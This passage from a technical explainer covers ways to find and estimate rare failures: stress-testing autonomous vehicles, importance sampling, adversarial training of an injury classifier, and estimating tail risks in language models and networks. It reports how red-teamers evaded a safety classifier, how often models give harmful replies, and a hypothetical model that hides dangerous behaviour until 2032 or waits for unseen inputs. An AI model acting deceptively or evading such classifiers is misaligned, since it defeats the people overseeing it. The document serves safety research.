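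The differential version searched 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. It found 28 paths, from 10 starting positions, on which the new system, ACAS X, failed and TCAS did not. It found 39 paths, from 22 starting positions, on which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. In some of the cases where only ACAS X failed, it warned pilots later than TCAS did. Later warnings reduce unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

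### Cars, flight plans and trucks

Koren and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Both search algorithms found collisions in all three scenarios, but deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than the other algorithm did.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning |
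|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting farther away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues blame the car for the collision in the second scenario, because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They had built the car with this weakness, so the result demonstrates the method but is not evidence that any commercial car is dangerous. In the other two scenarios, pedestrians turned into the car's path, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, much as Christiano counted only catastrophic decisions. This requires a definition of responsibility precise enough for a computer to check.

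Many failures may come from very few failure modes. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path, counting a turn of inconsistent length as a failure. In 5,000 runs of each method, routes from a navigation database produced no failures, random routes produced 5 and adaptive stress testing produced 4,394. Many of the failures came from placing two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another. The Good–Turing estimate can't correct for this, because it assumes random sampling and the search is designed to repeat its successes.

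Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial driving system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of a self-driving truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. In 2,000 random simulations, the truck never crashed. By the rule of three, the crash rate under the same noise model could still be as high as 0.15%. After 1,000 training episodes, adaptive stress testing caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs.

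Warner and colleagues also used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. They used it to generate sequences of sensor errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained the model on those and repeated the process. Only about 3% of runs ended in a crash, but the crashes were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing and much more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 compared with −2,870. Adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, but it had settled on much less likely ones with a similar pattern, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse.

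### Generative models as testers

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a common drawback of falsification methods. Generative models should help, because they learn a whole distribution of failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model generated sensor errors that made a car crash at an intersection. It covered a wide variety of failures and, in the vast majority of scenarios, produced crashes more often than an older method that repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the worst cases.

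A generative model can still neglect rare failure modes. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained one model on four kinds of intersection encounter. Crashes with cars from the north were the most frequent and soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked crashes with cars from other directions. The paper then trained a separate model for each direction, which was possible because the four directions were already known.

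Other generative models simulate the traffic itself. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes systems that learn road users' behaviour from recorded driving and then steer simulated vehicles toward a collision. Training on real traffic should make these collisions more plausible than those from a hand-written model. But the problem of support returns, because a model trained on recorded driving has little basis for generating behaviour that nobody recorded.

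### What a result means

A failure found in a simulator proves that the simulated system can violate the stated requirement under the allowed disturbances. Anyone with the simulator can check this by replaying the inputs, as the ARCH-COMP organisers do with each entry. The real system may not fail in the same way if the simulator is inaccurate. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them. This filters out failures caused by errors in a single simulator, but not those caused by errors that all three share.

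Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a specification, so they don't have to measure real sensor noise. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for errors that differ only in size, but less convincing when a sensor stops detecting a vehicle, which is a different kind of error. They did not test whether the simulated crashes would occur on a real truck.

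A failed search is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues' algorithm always returns the best path it found, even if that path contains no collision. For 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, they could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

In the forklift example, if the engineers assume that forklifts never brake harder than 2.5 metres per second squared, no search will find a violation because none exists within that limit. If a film of oil halved the robot's deceleration, forklift braking of 1.25 would be enough to violate the requirement, but a simulator without oil can't reveal this. The result also depends on how the requirement is worded. If it forbids only contact, the robot meets it on a dry floor with 17 centimetres to spare, even when the forklift brakes at 3 metres per second squared.

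The search can also miss a violation that exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses requirements deliberately chosen so that simulated annealing found violations in 55–90% of 1,000 searches, which means the other 10–45% missed them.

The miss rate largely determines how reassuring a failed search should be. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that its simulator contains a violation. If the search would miss an existing violation 20% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would miss one 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. The company could estimate the miss rate by planting known faults in the simulator and counting how many the search misses. But the estimate applies to unknown faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

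Some faults don't change the robustness score until they cause a failure, so the score can't guide the search towards them. For example, if a certain pattern on a box makes the robot swerve, its distance from the racks may look normal until that exact pattern appears. Srivastava's worst-case bound on adaptive testing describes the extreme case, in which earlier results don't help choose the next test.

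Coverage measures can also help judge a failed search. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest region of the disturbance space that contains no test. Keeping that region small is hard when there are many inputs. Trying ten values for each of the ten inputs in the speed-limit example would take 10 billion simulations, compared with the 1,500 that the ARCH-COMP tools used. Even a search with full coverage would cover only the disturbances the tester had included.

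### Training on the failures that a search finds

In adversarial training, engineers add each failure to the training data, retrain the system and search again, as Christiano proposed. The effect depends on what the system learns from the failures.

Suppose the company retrains its robot on the simulated forklift that brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the robot learns to stay 2 metres behind, it will keep to the rule for any forklift braking at up to 10 metres per second squared, under the same simulated conditions. If it learns only to react to a quirk of the simulated forklift, the next search may find nothing even though a real forklift would still cause a violation. Repeating the old tests can't show which of these it learned, so the engineers need a new search, preferably of a different kind.

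In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to use this process to make a system almost perfectly reliable. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce any injury to a character. A second model, the classifier, scored each continuation and blocked it if the score was too high. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophic failure.

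The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then put it through three rounds of attack, retraining it after each one. In the first round, paid contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to detect. In the second, another language model paraphrased the contractors' successful attacks. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

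| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a random test set with 2,447 injuries, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the set was too small to detect a modest improvement. Much of the classifier's reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

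The failures that contractors found after training were mostly milder. Before training, the worst in a sample of ten involved a character losing a hand. Afterwards, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But the researchers could still construct examples with explicit injuries that the final classifier accepted.

Ziegler later gave a more pessimistic assessment, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but had fallen well short. One researcher took about 40 minutes to find a continuation in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, below the 0.18% threshold.

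dmz attributes part of the problem to the attacks used in training. The researchers had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier saw few of the worst ones. The team also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from recognising telltale signs of the attacks. If so, the longer search times partly measured how well the classifier had learned the contractors' habits. dmz recommended retraining much more often during the attacks, so that contractors would have to abandon tactics that no longer worked.

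Later experiments partly supported the idea that larger models would do better. In simple classification tasks, larger language models needed fewer attack examples to become robust, and training against one attack also protected them against similar attacks. This protection is useful when unanticipated failures resemble known ones, but they may not.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Researchers hope that many different inputs lead to the same harmful internal state, so that engineers can train against that state without finding an input that causes it. In experiments on images and text, this method helped make models more robust to failures for which the researchers had supplied no examples. It still requires a training signal that reflects the harm, and some perturbed activations may not correspond to any real input.

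## Turning a search for failures into a probability

Adaptive stress testing steers toward failure, so engineers must correct for the steering to estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. The standard way to do this is importance sampling. Engineers draw cases from a distribution rich in failures, called the proposal, and weight each failure by its probability in ordinary use divided by its probability under the proposal.

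### How importance sampling works

Let $p(x)$ now be the probability of situation $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the situation ends in a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[w\,c], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

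To estimate it, draw $n$ cases from $q$ and average their weighted outcomes:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c(x_i) .$$

The same identity was used to reweight night data for the day shift, but in a simulator the company can choose the distribution it samples from.

Suppose overloaded pallets turn up in one simulated episode in 10,000, and the robot pulls down a rack in a tenth of those episodes. The true probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-5}$. The company reruns the simulator with an overloaded pallet in half the episodes, so each of these has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. In 10,000 episodes the robot pulls down about 500 racks, and the estimate is

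$$\frac{500 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-5} .$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 times that number. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million episodes for the same precision.

The method's coverage condition requires $q(x)$ to be positive wherever $p(x)\,c(x)$ is positive. The proposal can leave out harmless situations, but it must include every failure that ordinary use can produce. Any proposal that meets this condition gives an estimate that is right on average. The company, however, knows only the failures it has already found or imagined.

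### When the proposal misses a failure mode

Now suppose the robot runs into somebody because low sun blinds its camera, with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per episode. The total probability of a catastrophe is then $6 \times 10^{-5}$. The company modelled its proposal on failures from an earlier search, all of which involved overloaded pallets, and the proposal produces the sun-related accident only once in a billion episodes.

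A run of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly still give an estimate of about $10^{-5}$, with the same narrow interval. This estimate is six times too low, and the error can't be detected from the output. Over 10 million episodes of deployment, the company would see about 600 catastrophes instead of the 100 it expected.

The estimate is still right on average, but only because of extremely rare runs. About one run in 100,000 would include the accident with the sun. That accident has a weight of 50,000, so the estimated probability would jump to 5, although no probability can exceed 1.

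Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. In their example, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity is very high or very low, and the proposal is centred on the high failures. If the system fails above 4 or below −3.6 standard deviations, low failures are five times as likely as high ones, but the proposal would produce one only about once in 70 trillion draws. The estimate therefore comes out close to the probability of the high failures alone, again about a sixth of the true value, while the error calculated from the sample stays small.

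More draws would eventually correct the estimate, but the company can't tell how many it needs. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under a condition that often holds, the number is roughly $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the distribution of failures in ordinary use and the proposal. A $D$ of 10 requires about 22,000 draws, and a $D$ of 20 requires about 485 million. The company can't calculate $D$ without knowing the full range of failures, including those the proposal misses. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025), if there are too few draws, a badly chosen proposal gives an estimate of either zero or the probability of a smaller event within the set of failures.

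A common safeguard is to draw some of the cases from ordinary use. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, points out that this limits the weights: if a tenth of the cases come from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 10. The coverage condition then holds automatically, but the company still has to draw the missing failure. If 1,000 of its 10,000 episodes are ordinary, there is about a 5% chance that at least one includes the accident with the sun. For a 95% chance, the company would need 60,000 ordinary episodes. This safeguard therefore prevents absurd estimates such as 5, but it finds unforeseen failures no faster than ordinary testing does.

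Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead. They assume that if a situation causes a failure, any situation that is more extreme in every respect does too. It follows that any situation milder in every respect than a known safe one is also safe. Their method counts every situation it can't show to be safe in this way as a possible failure, then estimates the probability of that larger set. The assumption is plausible for heavier loads and harder braking, but it doesn't cover inputs the company left out of the simulator.

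### Learning from weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues built a proposal for an agent that almost never fails. The simulated humanoid described earlier fell too rarely to show which starting positions were dangerous, but earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier episodes to predict, from the starting position and the stage of training, how likely the agent was to fall.

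To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting positions, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated the process until the agent fell. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33. In a simulated driving task, where failure meant hitting a wall, it dropped from 1,000 to 5, and the median speed-up across five agents was 198-fold.

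The gains were smaller when they used the same predictor to estimate the probability of failure, because an estimate has to account for all failures, while a search can stop at the first. Ordinary testing needed 510,000 humanoid episodes to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed 15,000, a 34-fold reduction. In driving, the reduction was 14-fold.

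Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes. This check is good evidence that the proposal covered the failures that mattered in these two tasks. It was possible only because the failures were common enough for ordinary simulation to measure, and importance sampling is least necessary when that is true.

Their method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker predecessors. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This is a real concern because training tends to remove the failures that occur and leave the others. The researchers also tried restarting each final humanoid agent from the positions that had made it fall during training. One of the five agents never fell in this test, although it could still fall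 from other positions. The predictor did better because it could generalise to new positions.

If the predictor rates some dangerous positions as safe, a limited sample will often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside importance sampling and using the ordinary estimate if those tests find several failures. This would work for the robot with the low-sun fault, because 100,000 ordinary episodes would contain about six catastrophes. If both of its failure modes were 100 times rarer, the ordinary tests would usually find nothing, and the company would fall back on the importance-sampling estimate, which misses the low-sun fault.

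### Rare replies from language models

Language models have a similar problem of scale. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people use them so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful reply.

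Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured this on five fairly small open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They used 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one reply by choosing the most likely next word at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

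| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would on average flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

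To estimate the probability of a harmful reply with fewer samples, they used an unsafe copy of the model as the proposal. They made this copy by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. Both versions assign a known probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so the researchers could calculate each reply's weight exactly. Suppose the original model starts to comply with a request once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe copy does so half the time. If the original model then writes the rest of the reply, the weight is 0.0002, the same as for an overloaded pallet.

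With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues matched ordinary estimates with 10–20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. However, the comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary replies contained nothing harmful. For those requests, the ordinary replies show only that the probability of a harmful reply is probably below 0.03%. One estimate for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and at that rate it would take about 200 billion ordinary replies, on average, to get one harmful one.

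Coverage is again the main uncertainty. Angell and colleagues mixed the original model into the proposal at each token, so the proposal can produce any reply the original can. But it may still produce some of those replies very rarely. Suppose most of the original model's harmful replies begin with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway, while the unsafe copy nearly always begins by agreeing. The estimate would then probably leave out most of the risk.

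Even an accurate estimate for one request may be of little use in predicting the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. It is harder to search over the wording of requests as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance samplers that search over input text often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so estimate their probability as zero.

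### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

If the worst request in a test gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, a much larger set of requests will probably contain a worse one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values.

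Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, implies that for one broad family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above $\psi$ is nearly linear in $\psi$ far enough into the tail. They fit a line to their ten points and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Suppose the line puts the worst elicitation probability at $10^{-6}$ in 100 requests and $10^{-4}$ in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast for 100,000 requests is about 1.7%. Now suppose that one request in 20,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 requests would miss the phrase 95% of the time, and the fitted line would then be the same. But 100,000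 requests would almost certainly include the phrase, and the worst elicitation probability would be 100% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had evaluated. Many of the requests were for information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their misuse tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

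These results show that the extrapolation can work well when the same process generates both sets of requests. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the requests for each substance from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the extrapolation still works when the kind of request changes. They also warn that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

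The warehouse company could extrapolate from near misses in a similar way. Suppose that in its 100,000 episodes, the robot came within 50 centimetres of a rack 100 times, within 40 centimetres ten times and within 30 centimetres once. If every further 10 centimetres makes an approach ten times rarer, the robot will hit a rack about once in 100 million episodes. The rule-of-three bound from the same record is 3,000 times higher, and the whole difference comes from assuming that the trend continues. But if a pattern on a box made the robot swerve into a rack in one episode in a million, collisions would be about 100 times as common as this estimate.

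## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights and activations

If a pattern on a box makes the robot swerve, the cause lies in the robot's neural network, even if its camera has never recorded the pattern. A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, then applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The company can inspect every weight, even though the pattern may be nearly impossible to find.

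The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research organisation, wants to use this information to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the problem in terms of a network $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a catastrophe detector $C$, which returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The aim is to estimate

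$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

when it is too small to measure by random sampling. This is low-probability estimation. Christiano, who posed the problem of learning with catastrophes, returned to ARC as executive director to work on this agenda and calls it an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

One can know an event's probability without having an example of it. The hash function SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody has a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$.

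### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's simplest method passes an approximate distribution of inputs through the network, whereas an ordinary test runs one input at a time. It models the inputs as a normal distribution with their mean and covariance. It then calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's activations, treats those activations as normally distributed too, and repeats this for each later layer. If the detector is also a network, the method continues through the detector's layers, and the last step estimates the probability of a catastrophe.

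Suppose a network receives two independent standard normal inputs, applies a ReLU to each, and adds the results. A sum above 5 is a catastrophe. Each ReLU output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so the sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68. A normal distribution with that mean and variance exceeds 5 with probability $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$. The true probability is $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, about 1,100 times higher, because the sum's actual distribution has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

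Knowing more about a network's structure could give estimates far beyond the reach of sampling. In ARC's example, the detector flags an output only if it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers identify a feature, a pattern in the activations, that makes the output large in each direction. If each feature is active 1% of the time and they are all independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

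$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40} .$$

If the 20 features always switch on together, however, the probability is 1%. A much weaker connection can also ruin the estimate. Suppose that in one situation in a million, each feature is active with probability 90%. The probability of a catastrophe is then at least

$$10^{-6} \times 0.9^{20} \approx 10^{-7} ,$$

which is $10^{33}$ times the original estimate. The correlation between any two features would be only about 0.00008, far too small to detect in 100,000 samples. To find it, researchers would have to discover from the weights that the features share a cause.

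Passing a distribution from layer to layer can lose this information. In another of ARC's examples, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that keeps no record of how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. ARC therefore regards layer-by-layer modelling as a useful illustration with fundamental flaws, and thinks a better method would have to analyze the whole network at once.

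### Tests on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model chose a particular token as the most likely next one. The inputs were random sequences of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens whose probability of being chosen was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, then allowed each estimator only 65,536 model runs.

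The main alternative to importance sampling was activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to sampled activations and extends it into the tail. The best version splits each sample's activations just before the final layer into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ real samples give $n^2$ artificial ones.

Suppose a token appears only if both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one sample in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the token has a probability of $10^{-8}$. Among 65,536 samples, about seven would have an unusual first part and about seven an unusual second part, but probably none would have both. Pairing every first part with every second part would give 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of them with both parts unusual, which gives the right probability. But the parts can be uncorrelated without being independent,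 and then the estimate can be badly wrong.

Importance sampling performed best overall, followed by the recombination method, which also beat ordinary sampling. Fitting a normal distribution to the target token's lead over its rivals was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Parulekar and Liu repeated these tests in July 2026 with a method called multilevel splitting. They define a score $s$ as the target token's lead over its strongest rival, so the model chooses the token when $s$ reaches zero. The method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones, using rising thresholds $\ell_k$ that start at minus infinity and end at zero:

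$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s \ge \ell_k \mid s \ge \ell_{k-1}\big) .$$

The method starts with a population of activations, discards those below the first threshold and copies the rest. It then shifts the copies at random, keeping them above the threshold and favouring activations that are likely under a distribution fitted to real ones. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

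Which estimator came out best depended on how the score treated errors. Wu and Hilton had used

$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1 ,$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. On this score, the recombination method beat multilevel splitting because it tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu made the two penalties roughly equal, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model.

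Wu and Hilton's score is also infinite when an estimate is zero, as importance sampling's estimates often were for the rarest tokens. They avoided infinite scores by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their own score handles zeros without an adjustment, which probably helps explain why importance sampling no longer came first. The "true" probabilities are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

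A company deciding whether to deploy a robot has good reason to penalize underestimates of its failure rate more heavily than overestimates. But a method that is safer only because it usually guesses too high may not stay safe on a different network.

Both activation methods have a more basic limitation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves normally until then. An otherwise identical model without this check could have the same final-layer activations on every sample where the check finds an earlier year. As in the two-robot argument, recombination and multilevel splitting would then give the same estimate for both models, because they use only those activations and the weights after them. To tell the models apart, an estimator would have to examine the earlier layers, which Hilton hopes future methods will do.

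Multilevel splitting can also produce activations that no real text would cause, so Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than safety guarantees.

### Accurate estimates for random networks

ARC's strongest result so far does use the weights of every layer. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The normal approximation tracks only the means and covariances of the activations, which are their first- and second-order cumulants. The new method improves on it by also tracking higher-order cumulants. These are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one, including the kind of skew that spoiled the estimate for the tiny network.

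In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total is usually close to normal, and a few corrections make the normal approximation much more accurate. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. For networks of a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version can match the accuracy of sampling with about $n$ times less computation if the required error is small enough.

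They also tested the method on rare events, using 205 random networks with 256 neurons per layer. The event was a value above 3 in the last hidden layer. With about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ random samples, the method's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times below $1/N$, or about two in a million. At that probability, $N$ random samples would contain no such event 99% of the time. The method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times below $1/N$.

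Its advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it does less arithmetic.

### Networks that have learned something

Training can create a check for the year 2032, which a random network would not be expected to contain. Particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal in a trained network, and the method would need a way to identify which to track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that a second algorithm would build up during training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained.

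In the same article, ARC conjectures that an estimator that reasons from a network's structure can, given suitable advice, always do at least as well as sampling with the same computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. Matching sampling would not be enough for unseen catastrophes, because if a catastrophe is rarer than about one in $N$, always answering zero has a lower mean squared error than taking $N$ samples. The estimator has to beat sampling, and ARC expects it to do so when a network has a lot of structure.

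ARC had also conjectured that an estimator could always beat sampling by a modest, logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in work with ARC, although the speedup is possible in several cases. The counterexample leaves the original principle open.

Computation is another barrier, because accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard. ARC gives the example of a function with $N$ possible inputs that has a 50% chance of containing exactly one catastrophic input and otherwise contains none, where checking which is true would take too much computation. The sensible estimate of the catastrophe probability is $1/(2N)$, but the true value is either zero or $1/N$. The estimate is right on average over functions that look alike,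 but it isn't an upper bound for the one in use. ARC responds that a trained network is not an arbitrary program, and that if training produced a dangerous mechanism, the record of training should contain the information needed to notice it.

### The detector and the input distribution

Even a perfect estimator would need a good definition of catastrophe. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted AI to detect catastrophes, with extra time to examine each proposed action. If this detector recognised only one catastrophe in a thousand, the estimate would be far too low, but a dangerous model could still receive a higher estimate than a safe one. The method fails if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic action and the model can predict this.

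The estimate also applies only to the specified input distribution. If the warehouse company's description of that distribution includes no people in the aisles, the estimated risk to people will be zero, however accurately the estimator models the network.

Researchers can widen the test distribution without finding a dangerous input. In Hilton's example, a tester cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032 but can randomize details such as the president's name. Suppose the model behaves dangerously only when three such details all look right, and each random choice has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking right. If the choices are independent, the dangerous behaviour has a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the test distribution. An estimator that accounted for how the three checks combine could detect the behaviour even if no test document had triggered it.

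In 2032, the probability could be close to one. The small estimate would therefore be useful as a warning that the mechanism exists, but not as a forecast of how often it will act. ARC also acknowledges that a deceptive model might wait for an input that the testers don't know about and can't generate. In that case, the distribution would have to include whatever information the model has about its future inputs.

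### Training against the estimate

An estimator of this kind could also change how networks learn. In ordinary training, a catastrophe that never occurs has no effect on the gradient. If $\hat P(\theta)$ is the estimated probability of a catastrophe for a network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is its cost, developers could instead minimize

$$\text{average ordinary cost} + L\,\hat P(\theta) .$$

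As long as $\hat P$ changes smoothly with the weights, training can reduce it without a single example of the catastrophe.

For the earlier policy that took tighter turns around the racks, an estimate within 30% of the true probability of catastrophe would give an expected loss between 7 and 13 per episode. This is much larger than the extra reward of 1, so training would discourage the tighter turns even if no catastrophe had been recorded.

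Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a task with no rare catastrophe, training a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. Training on the estimates worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimator is reliable only for random networks, and the trained network stops being random as it learns.

Using importance sampling to produce $\hat P$ would again require examples of failures. Wu and Hilton point out that this amounts to adversarial training, because the method has to find failures before the network can learn from them.

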